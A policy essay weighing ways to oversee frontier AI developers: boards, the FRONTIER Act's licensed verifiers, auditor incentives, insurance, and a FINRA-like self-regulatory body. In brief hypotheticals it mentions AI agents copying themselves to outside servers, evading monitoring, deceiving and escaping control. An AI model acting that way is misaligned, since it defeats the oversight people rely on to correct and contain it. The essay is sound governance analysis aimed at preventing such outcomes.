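This may make Anthropic's board more cautious. The trustees don't profit directly from a rushed release, so they have less reason to accept the gamble described above. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would weaken their financial motive too, and they can do so without losing their vote. But neither the trustees nor the founders have to answer to the people a disaster would harm. An amendment could also take away the trust's power, which otherwise has no end date. The structure protects the public if the trustees and founders have good judgement and keep it under commercial pressure,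 but outsiders can do little to correct them if they don't.

Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so a director who blocked a release might have to oppose the person who can replace the whole board. Even a board with full legal control can have little practical power. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

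### The case for boards

A board can still do things that officials can't easily do. It can stop a release the same day it learns of a problem, without citing a statute or waiting for a hearing. It can also assign engineers to fix the problem, change executives' bonuses or dismiss a manager who hid it. An agency usually has to order a result and leave the company to achieve it.

Employees may also stay franker if the government cannot read the auditor's notes, provided the company lets the auditor speak to them at all.

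Directors also have legal reasons to listen to auditors. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. After the 737 MAX crashes, shareholders accused Boeing's directors of having no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. An auditor's written report makes such a claim stronger because it is evidence that the directors were told about the risk.

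The duty is narrow because shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is harder than proving carelessness. They also normally sue after the damage is done. Any money they recover goes to the company, and in Boeing's case it came from the directors' insurers. A board that reads a warning, discusses it properly and decides to take the risk will usually not be liable, even if the risk falls mostly on other people.

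Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets a board give up profit for safety with less fear of a lawsuit. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, which excludes people a dangerous model might injure.

Sending each audit report to officials on the same day as the board committee would preserve most of the benefits of reporting to boards. Directors could act just as quickly, and their legal duties would stay the same. Some employees would become more guarded, but officials could reduce this effect by promising not to use an engineer's candid remarks to the auditor against that engineer. The committee would have to decide how to respond to a bad finding knowing that officials had read it too.

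## The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers licensed by government

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill that would require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer does enough to prevent a catastrophe. Its findings would go to the government and the developer on the same day.

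The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to two proposals. Under Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" proposal, developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball compares his version to bank supervision, though banks do not hire their examiners. Ball would let developers choose whether to join, and would protect those that joined from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

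Hadfield and Ball both doubt that legislators know enough to write good rules for frontier AI or could keep those rules current. Competing verifiers could keep improving their methods. The FRONTIER Act keeps licensed, competing verifiers, but it makes assessment compulsory and gives developers no protection from lawsuits.

### From the June draft to December

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much longer discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. It would have made companies with more than $500 million in revenue hire licensed auditors every six months. CAISI would have overseen the scheme with $300 million over three years. The rules would then have expired unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion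 Draft* (2026).

The sponsors then split up the draft, and Obernolte introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The bill has no expiry date. It gives CAISI's role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but authorises no money for the office beyond fees to run a register of developers.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress had not passed the bill by the start of December, and it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January.

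Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats have 56, and the president can veto them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore expects bipartisan bills to do best, and names the FRONTIER Act as one. Trahan could lose that advantage by dropping Obernolte. Until she publishes her version, the July text is the best guide to how the scheme would work.

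### Which developers the bill covers

H.R. 9925 sorts developers into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
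| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, says it covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and spares start-ups. Obernolte says it will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

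The revenue test would let a company with rich investors spend $10 billion on a dangerous model and avoid the IVO by selling very little. If its revenue stayed below $50 million, it would not even need a safety framework. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if powerful models became much cheaper to train.

Very large developers would have two outside checks. An ordinary auditor, who needs no licence, would report once a year on whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The IVO would assess whether the framework, the company's governance and its protections were good enough. Fathom, defending the June draft in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compared the IVO's work to a crash test. H.R. 9925 would make that work broader than a crash test by also requiring the IVO to examine how the company makes decisions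 and uses its models internally.

### What the verifier must decide

The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The IVO must decide whether the developer has reduced these risks enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh them.

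That test could be permissive. Read literally, it would let a developer pass with a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, provided the model's expected benefits exceeded $10 billion. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. Each IVO would propose its own methods for applying the test, within minimum requirements from the Under Secretary, so two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

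The IVO would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier favourable conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary and the developer. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to see whether someone else could reproduce a finding.

The developer would have to give the IVO prompt access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose narrow security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any that limited its work. This is a large improvement on the White House accord, which lets developers limit what evaluators see.

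### How a verifier gains and loses its licence

An applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would prescribe and check corrections. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

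The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protections, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

This gives IVOs a strong reason to record the problems they find. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO's mistaken approval could go undiscovered for years. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed, since doing so would leave developers with almost nobody to hire.

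An IVO would face little legal liability. If a catastrophe followed its approval, only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A negligent IVO would owe nothing for billions of dollars of damage, whereas investors could sue KPMG over Silicon Valley Bank. The immunity might attract firms that could never insure themselves against such claims, but it would also remove one of the main pressures that keep ordinary auditors careful.

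### After a bad report

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring would probably miss an AI agent that copied itself to an outside server. The Under Secretary and the developer receive the report at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

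Officials could also demand the full report and the evidence behind it. This access, the IVO's duty to report, and the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment would together give the American government roughly the tools British regulators have for overseeing banks. The bill exempts these files from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public would depend on the redacted copy. Officials who thought a developer had hidden too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

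The rules for the annual compliance audit are less carefully drafted. One clause gives officials only the redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact. AVERI, the non-profit Brundage founded, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants its auditing provisions clarified, according to Capitol Releases.

Officials would still learn about the company mainly from the IVO. The bill gives them no general power to enter a developer's offices, question its engineers or test its models. The government would license and check the IVOs, but it would not examine developers the way the Federal Reserve examines banks.

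Officials' powers to act on a bad report would also be uneven. They could seek fines of up to $1 million a day from a developer that refused the IVO access, missed a deadline or misled them. They would have less power over a developer that filed every document on time and promised to repair its monitoring next year, even if the IVO called that inadequate. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the section on IVOs sets no penalty for breaking them. A court could fine the developer for breaching its own safety framework, though the framework might not cover the problem.

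The Secretary of Commerce could stop the model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer the case. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order halting the model's training, release or internal use for up to 45 days. If the danger left no time for notice, the order could be issued without it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing and then go to court. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

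These would also be the only orders any federal official could use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about the June draft, called the use of such ill-fitting powers without due process a serious problem that legislation should fix. The bill would only partly fix it, because officials could still restrict a model for another stated reason, such as a non-imminent threat to national security.

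Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Jim Germer, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026), likewise warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Fathom's request seems the most useful change Congress could make. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners acted too late even though they had many powers milder than a shutdown, and an Under Secretary who could only order a shutdown would probably wait longer. A deadline for resolving each serious finding, with daily fines after it passed, would supply much of the missing pressure.

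### State laws

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

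The clause is narrower than the June draft's, which would have covered state laws on AI model development generally. For example, California's requirement to publish summaries of training data would probably remain in force under H.R. 9925 because it does not concern catastrophic risk. But the bill's clause is permanent, whereas the draft's would have expired after three years. The bill's clause also protects every AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. A state could not order an audit of a company just below the $1 billion spending threshold, even though no federal auditor would check it.

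Much of the opposition dates from June and targeted the broader draft. More than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the restriction on state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed it. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that states had been a backstop while Congress stalled.

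AVERI's more practical objection to H.R. 9925 is that state laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. If the bill became law in March 2027, states would lose their powers at once, but large developers would not need a framework or an annual audit until March 2028. The Under Secretary would have to write licensing rules by September 2027, but would have no deadline for granting a licence. If the first IVO were licensed in March 2028, the developers would have until March 2029 to hire an IVO, and its first report might not arrive for another six months.

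Trahan's new version would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. That would solve most of this problem, but it would make the bill less appealing to companies that want a single national standard.

### The developer chooses and pays

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that the company supports compulsory outside audits. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement of this kind. It has not endorsed the rest of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support is valuable, but the bill would let the company pick its own IVO.

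Under H.R. 9925 a developer must "retain" a licensed IVO, and nothing stops it from replacing a strict one with a lenient one when the contract ends. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report each year on how independent the IVOs were. For the annual compliance audit, the bill also bans payments that depend on the result. But an auditor can expect to lose a client over a bad report even if the fee is the same either way.

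The Institute for Law & AI considers this the main flaw in proposals of this kind. Hadfield's and Ball's markets work only if verifiers compete on quality, but a developer that chooses its own verifier may prefer one that finds little. A credible threat to revoke licences would give verifiers a reason to be thorough. Which incentive is stronger depends on how easily the government can detect a bad assessment.

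Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied a similar problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to different rules for two years.

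Plants in the treatment group got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers measured 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more honestly in the treatment group, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

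Plants in the treatment group also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

The trial is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt the results, and that a regulator can reduce this corruption. It cannot show which change mattered most, because the plants in the treatment group received all the changes at once. Congress therefore could not assume that a central fund alone, for example, would work as well.

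The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy. A technician can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. An official can also catch invented or careless work by rerunning an IVO's test of a model or rereading the logs it sampled. But nobody can measure whether the IVO was right to judge a developer's protections adequate, so an IVO that wanted to please its client could run every test honestly and then interpret the results in the developer's favor.

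The number of firms also matters. In Gujarat, the regulator could do without a bad auditor because there were many others. Even with only three IVOs and five developers, though, random assignment stops a developer from rewarding a lenient IVO with another contract, but not from offering the IVO's staff jobs or hiring the IVO for other work.

### Three ways to change the incentives

The Under Secretary could assign IVOs to developers, as the regulator did in Gujarat. If officials could choose any IVO, they could punish a company they disliked with a hostile one or reward a company they favored with a lenient one, so a lottery among qualified IVOs would be safer. A new IVO would need months to learn how a developer works, which is a reason to assign it for perhaps three years at a time.

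Assignment also weakens the market that Hadfield and Ball want, since an IVO that gets clients by lottery has less reason to improve. Officials could give more assignments to the IVOs whose work held up best when others repeated it. Assigning IVOs would require amending H.R. 9925, which makes the developer responsible for hiring one.

A common fund would break the direct link between the developer's money and the IVO's income. Developers would pay a levy into the fund, much as listed companies pay for the PCAOB, and the fund would pay the IVOs. At $5 million for each of five developers, the cost would be a modest $25 million a year. But a developer that still chose its IVO could reward a lenient one with renewal, even though the fund paid the fee. An IVO on a fixed fee would also have an incentive to do as little as possible, and five large companies could lobby Congress to keep the levy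 low. A fund therefore makes most sense together with assignment and rechecks.

The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to send in a strict assessor and charge a careless developer more. In another article, the Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner gains only part of the benefit of a fireproof house, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains much more. An insurer that covered several frontier developers would similarly want all of them to hear about a flaw it found at one.

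Insurance works only if the developer would otherwise have to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point about California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The FRONTIER Act creates no new right to sue developers for the harm their models cause. According to National Law Review, Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it.

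Insurers may also be poor judges of the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security. A law could give insurers access to developers, but they would still lack a history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price.

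The largest disasters would exceed any policy. Suppose the law required $10 billion of coverage and a developer had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The insurer's expected annual loss would be $100 million, and society's would be $10 billion. The insurer would have enough at stake to pay for a very thorough assessment, but it would lose no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one. It would therefore have a strong incentive to prevent accidents but much less incentive to limit their size.

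Catastrophe bonds could raise the limit by bringing in other investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers pay investors regular interest, and that investors lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe happens. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover. Congress would have to stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it owned, since that would put no outsider's money at risk. A mutual insurer owned by all the developers would be better, because each would have to pay for the others' mistakes. But the members might still agree to apply lax standards to one another.

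Because IVOs would have only about five clients, assigning them from a small pool, paying them centrally and having government recheck their work looks more practical than waiting for an insurance market to develop. Insurance could come later, and officials could then treat an insurer's willingness to cover a developer as a second opinion on the IVO's work.

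## A self-regulatory body supervised by government

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would compete for developers' business. Several proposals from 2026 would instead make every frontier developer answer to a single self-regulatory organization (SRO), which would write the industry's safety rules. An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision. All these proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

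### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit, but a brokerage must be a member to trade securities for customers. It has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

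FINRA drafts its own rules and the SEC approves them. A major change goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's staff examine the brokerages too. If an examiner finds that a firm sold risky products to retired customers without checking whether they were suitable, FINRA can demand documents and testimony. FINRA's *Enforcement* sets out what happens next. If the violation did little harm, FINRA may send a private warning called a Cautionary Action Letter. For a more serious one, it proposes a settlement, which a separate office within FINRA must approve before FINRA publishes it. If the firm refuses to settle, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and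 finally to a federal court. Penalties range from fines and repayments to customers up to expulsion, which usually forces the firm to close.

An auditor such as KPMG can refuse to approve a client's accounts, but it cannot fine the client, and the client can replace it. A brokerage cannot replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator or negotiate what its examiners look at. The industry still funds FINRA, and although no single firm can punish it by taking its business elsewhere, there is a danger that members will act together to pressure it.

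### FINRA's enforcement record

FINRA uses its most severe penalties, mostly against individuals and rarely against firms. Between 2020 and 2024, it expelled 19 firms and imposed about 1,100 bars on individuals, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

FINRA has been bringing fewer cases. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, although total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million. A few very large fines probably explain the rise, since the number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to 10. The money FINRA ordered firms to repay customers fell 35%, to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

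These figures cannot show how much misconduct FINRA missed, because a falling caseload could mean either that brokers behave better or that FINRA has become more lenient. In 2025 FINRA asked a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to review its enforcement. In *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, however, Eckert and Paredes (2026) state that they relied on meetings and their own judgement, not data analysis or an audit. They call case statistics an imperfect measure of success and want FINRA to consider alternatives to formal action. FINRA has already begun offering firms a meeting when a case reaches its enforcement staff and another before the staff propose charges. These meetings may prevent mistakes, but they also give firms more chances to persuade FINRA to drop a case.

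There is some evidence that FINRA treats powerful members leniently. It disciplined very few investment bankers between 2008 and mid-2013, a period that includes the financial crisis. One law firm argues that small brokerages still bear much of FINRA's enforcement. FINRA disputes the law firm's figures, saying that formal actions against small firms have risen only modestly since 2020 (see InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*).

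Government enforcement may be no better in this respect. *The SEC and the Financial Industry*, a study summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012), found that defendants from big firms fared better than those from smaller ones in the SEC's own cases up to April 2007. Big firms might commit less serious violations, or they might have better lawyers. Either way, self-regulation alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. The pattern is worrying for AI because nearly every member of an AI body would be a big firm.

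### Four plans for AI

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Google adopted the idea two months later in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) then worked out the details that the others had left open.

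| Plan | Who tests | Who enforces | Who sits on the board | Who pays | Which agency supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June | Outside audit firms | The body, by unspecified means | Independent directors and industry representatives | Industry | Perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy |
| Hassabis, 14 July | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not go on sale | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives, among others | Mostly industry | Not named |
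| Bessent, reported in July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | SEC |
| Thomas, 30 July | The body's own staff | The body for lighter penalties, the supervisor for heavier ones | A majority of independents; developers elect the rest | Companies that sell computing power | A new Commerce Department agency built from part of CAISI |

Google's plan is the closest to an ordinary audit. Once a year, an audit firm would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would see a standard set of documents, such as the model cards in which developers describe their models. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Such an audit would probably provide less assurance than even the lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, since auditors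 at that level also test a model themselves. Google expects auditors to test models against common standards once the FARO has adopted some. The company's president of global affairs calls the audits voluntary in Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

Hassabis's proposal focuses on the models. Developers would share each new model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. Sharing would be voluntary at first and compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough. But it would only encourage developers to maintain strong security and vet their staff, so it would learn little about how a company is run.

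The body Thomas proposes would do most of what FINRA does. Its staff would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass its safety tests. He would pay engineers about $1 million a year, so 100 engineers would cost ten times CAISI's budget.

A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the charge on to their customers. Thomas argues that this would reduce any one developer's financial influence over the body and also raise money from the use of foreign models on American computers. But three of the largest providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build AI models, so the levy would give the body less independence from its members than it first appears.

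Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

### How the Bessent plan stalled

In July the plan looked likely to succeed. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, which would have let Wall Street and the AI companies help set safety standards. Sam Altman, Satya Nadella and Elon Musk had praised Hassabis's similar proposal. Hassabis wanted a body operating before the end of the year and called the administration's signals "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

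Officials circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk had each spoken to President Trump. They worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

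Bessent was by then making a similar argument in public. He told a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. At the end of that month the companies signed the White House accord, which creates no regulator.

Even a signed order would have created only a weak version of FINRA. Thomas explains that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Without a new law, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims. The president could also require companies that sell AI to the government to follow the body's standards, which might bind a developer with large federal contracts but not one that could do without them.

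### A disputed finding under Thomas's design

Of the four, only Thomas explains what would happen if a developer rejected a finding. For example, his examiners might discover that engineers used a new model for three weeks of internal research before it had passed a required test of whether it could evade monitoring. The company might reply that its earlier tests were enough.

The two sides would first try to reach a settlement that fixes the problem. For example, the company might agree to finish the test and accept stricter monitoring for a time. If they couldn't settle, the dispute would go to formal adjudication, which Thomas expects to be rare. The loser could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court.

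Thomas sets no deadlines for these steps. A developer would want a quick decision on a new model, which could not go on sale until it passed, but would gain from prolonging appeals over a model already in use. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, but Thomas would leave suspensions of released models and large fines to the supervisor, so urgent cases would depend on officials acting quickly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the law set deadlines for the agency's review and state whether a model may stay in use during an appeal.

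The appeal to the board raises another problem, because some of its members would have recent ties to the developer's rivals. They could learn about an unreleased model and might profit from a harsh decision. They might also go easy on the company in the hope of similar treatment later. Letting only the independent members hear appeals would be safer.

### Whether the members would control their regulator

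Self-regulation in finance has failed this way before. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided odd eighths for many shares. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which the dealers largely ran, was supposed to police them. After economists exposed the practice in 1994, the SEC made the organisation give the public more seats on its board.

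FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar margin for AI. Majorities of both the industry members and the existing independents would have to approve each new independent member, and the supervisor could veto the choice. This process should select people whom the companies respect, but it also lets the companies keep out anyone they consider too strict.

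Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations) of "composition drift", in which even properly chosen public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. They also compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

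Thomas replies that developers will want the body to scrutinise their rivals. A company that already protects its model weights well has good reason to support a strict security rule, because its competitors would have to spend more to comply. This argument is less persuasive for rules that would burden every member heavily, such as a three-month delay before each release, because all the members would gain by keeping such a rule weak. Thomas would therefore let the supervisor ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate. This power would probably be his most useful protection against capture, provided that the supervisor knew enough to notice what was missing.

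The companies could also influence which harms the body looks at. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) would accept a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but would not let them replace public oversight.

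Congress could get many of the benefits without giving developers any seats on the board. The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, also has industry funding and freedom over pay, but the SEC appoints its board. Thomas argues that Congress does not give ordinary agencies this freedom over pay and funding. That may be true, but the PCAOB has it without letting the firms it oversees elect their own representatives. The disadvantage is that political appointees can be removed for political reasons. The SEC recently replaced almost the whole PCAOB board, and Thomas wants to protect the board he proposes from similar treatment.

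### Government control and the Constitution

The Cato Institute worries about the opposite, that the government will take over the body. In 1934, Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC a few years later, said the government should keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review the exchanges' decisions and change their rules. The Cato Institute concedes that some of this was justified. It expects the government to gain similar control over an AI body, which would then lose the speed that was the reason for creating it.

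Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects named in the law and require it to give reasons that a court could review. Those limits might slow the drift toward government control. But if the body did its job badly, more government control would be an improvement, because a slower regulator that had learned from its failures would be better than a fast one that the companies controlled.

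The Cato Institute would prefer several smaller private bodies, each supervised by an existing agency. A body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the health department, while CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. This would make good use of the agencies' expertise, but some incidents could concern both bodies, such as an AI agent breaking into a laboratory's computers and ordering dangerous material. Also, no existing agency specialises in models that escape human control.

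The law also requires some government control. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let private organisations help to regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, used this argument when FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. A federal appeals court concluded, in a preliminary ruling, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that banned a developer from releasing its models would be doing something very similar. Thomas deals with much of this problem by having the supervisor decide suspensions and approve every rule.

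In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) objects more broadly that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint officials who wield real executive power, usually with the Senate's consent, and Congress can relax this only for lesser officials. Nobody at FINRA holds such an appointment. Morgan writes for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market litigation group that has made the same argument in a pending case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

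If the courts agreed with Morgan, Thomas could not fix his plan by giving the supervisor a few more powers, because Morgan objects to private staff examining companies and writing rules at all. The two also disagree about what the president should control. Thomas wants a private board that only its own members can remove, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan objects to power that the president cannot control.

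A more cautious law could let the private body run tests and recommend action, while leaving every binding order to properly appointed officials. Such a law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, but the officials would need enough expertise of their own to judge the recommendations.

### Trust abroad

Hassabis and Google hope that an American body would lead to international standards. Google suggests that friendly governments should accept one another's approvals, so a model that passed in the United States could go on sale elsewhere without more tests.

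Nguyen and colleagues doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would readily trust a body funded by American companies. In June the US government cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's best models, so an ally that relied on American approvals might worry about what else the White House could decide. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would also have to follow the body's rules without a vote on them.

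Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and keep industry money out of decisions about what counts as safe. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but institutions that serve the public interest would run the evaluations. Developers would also commit both money and access for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either. This would make the body much more independent than the other plans do, but it would still need money from a neutral source. Congress is the obvious source, but it has given even CAISI very little.

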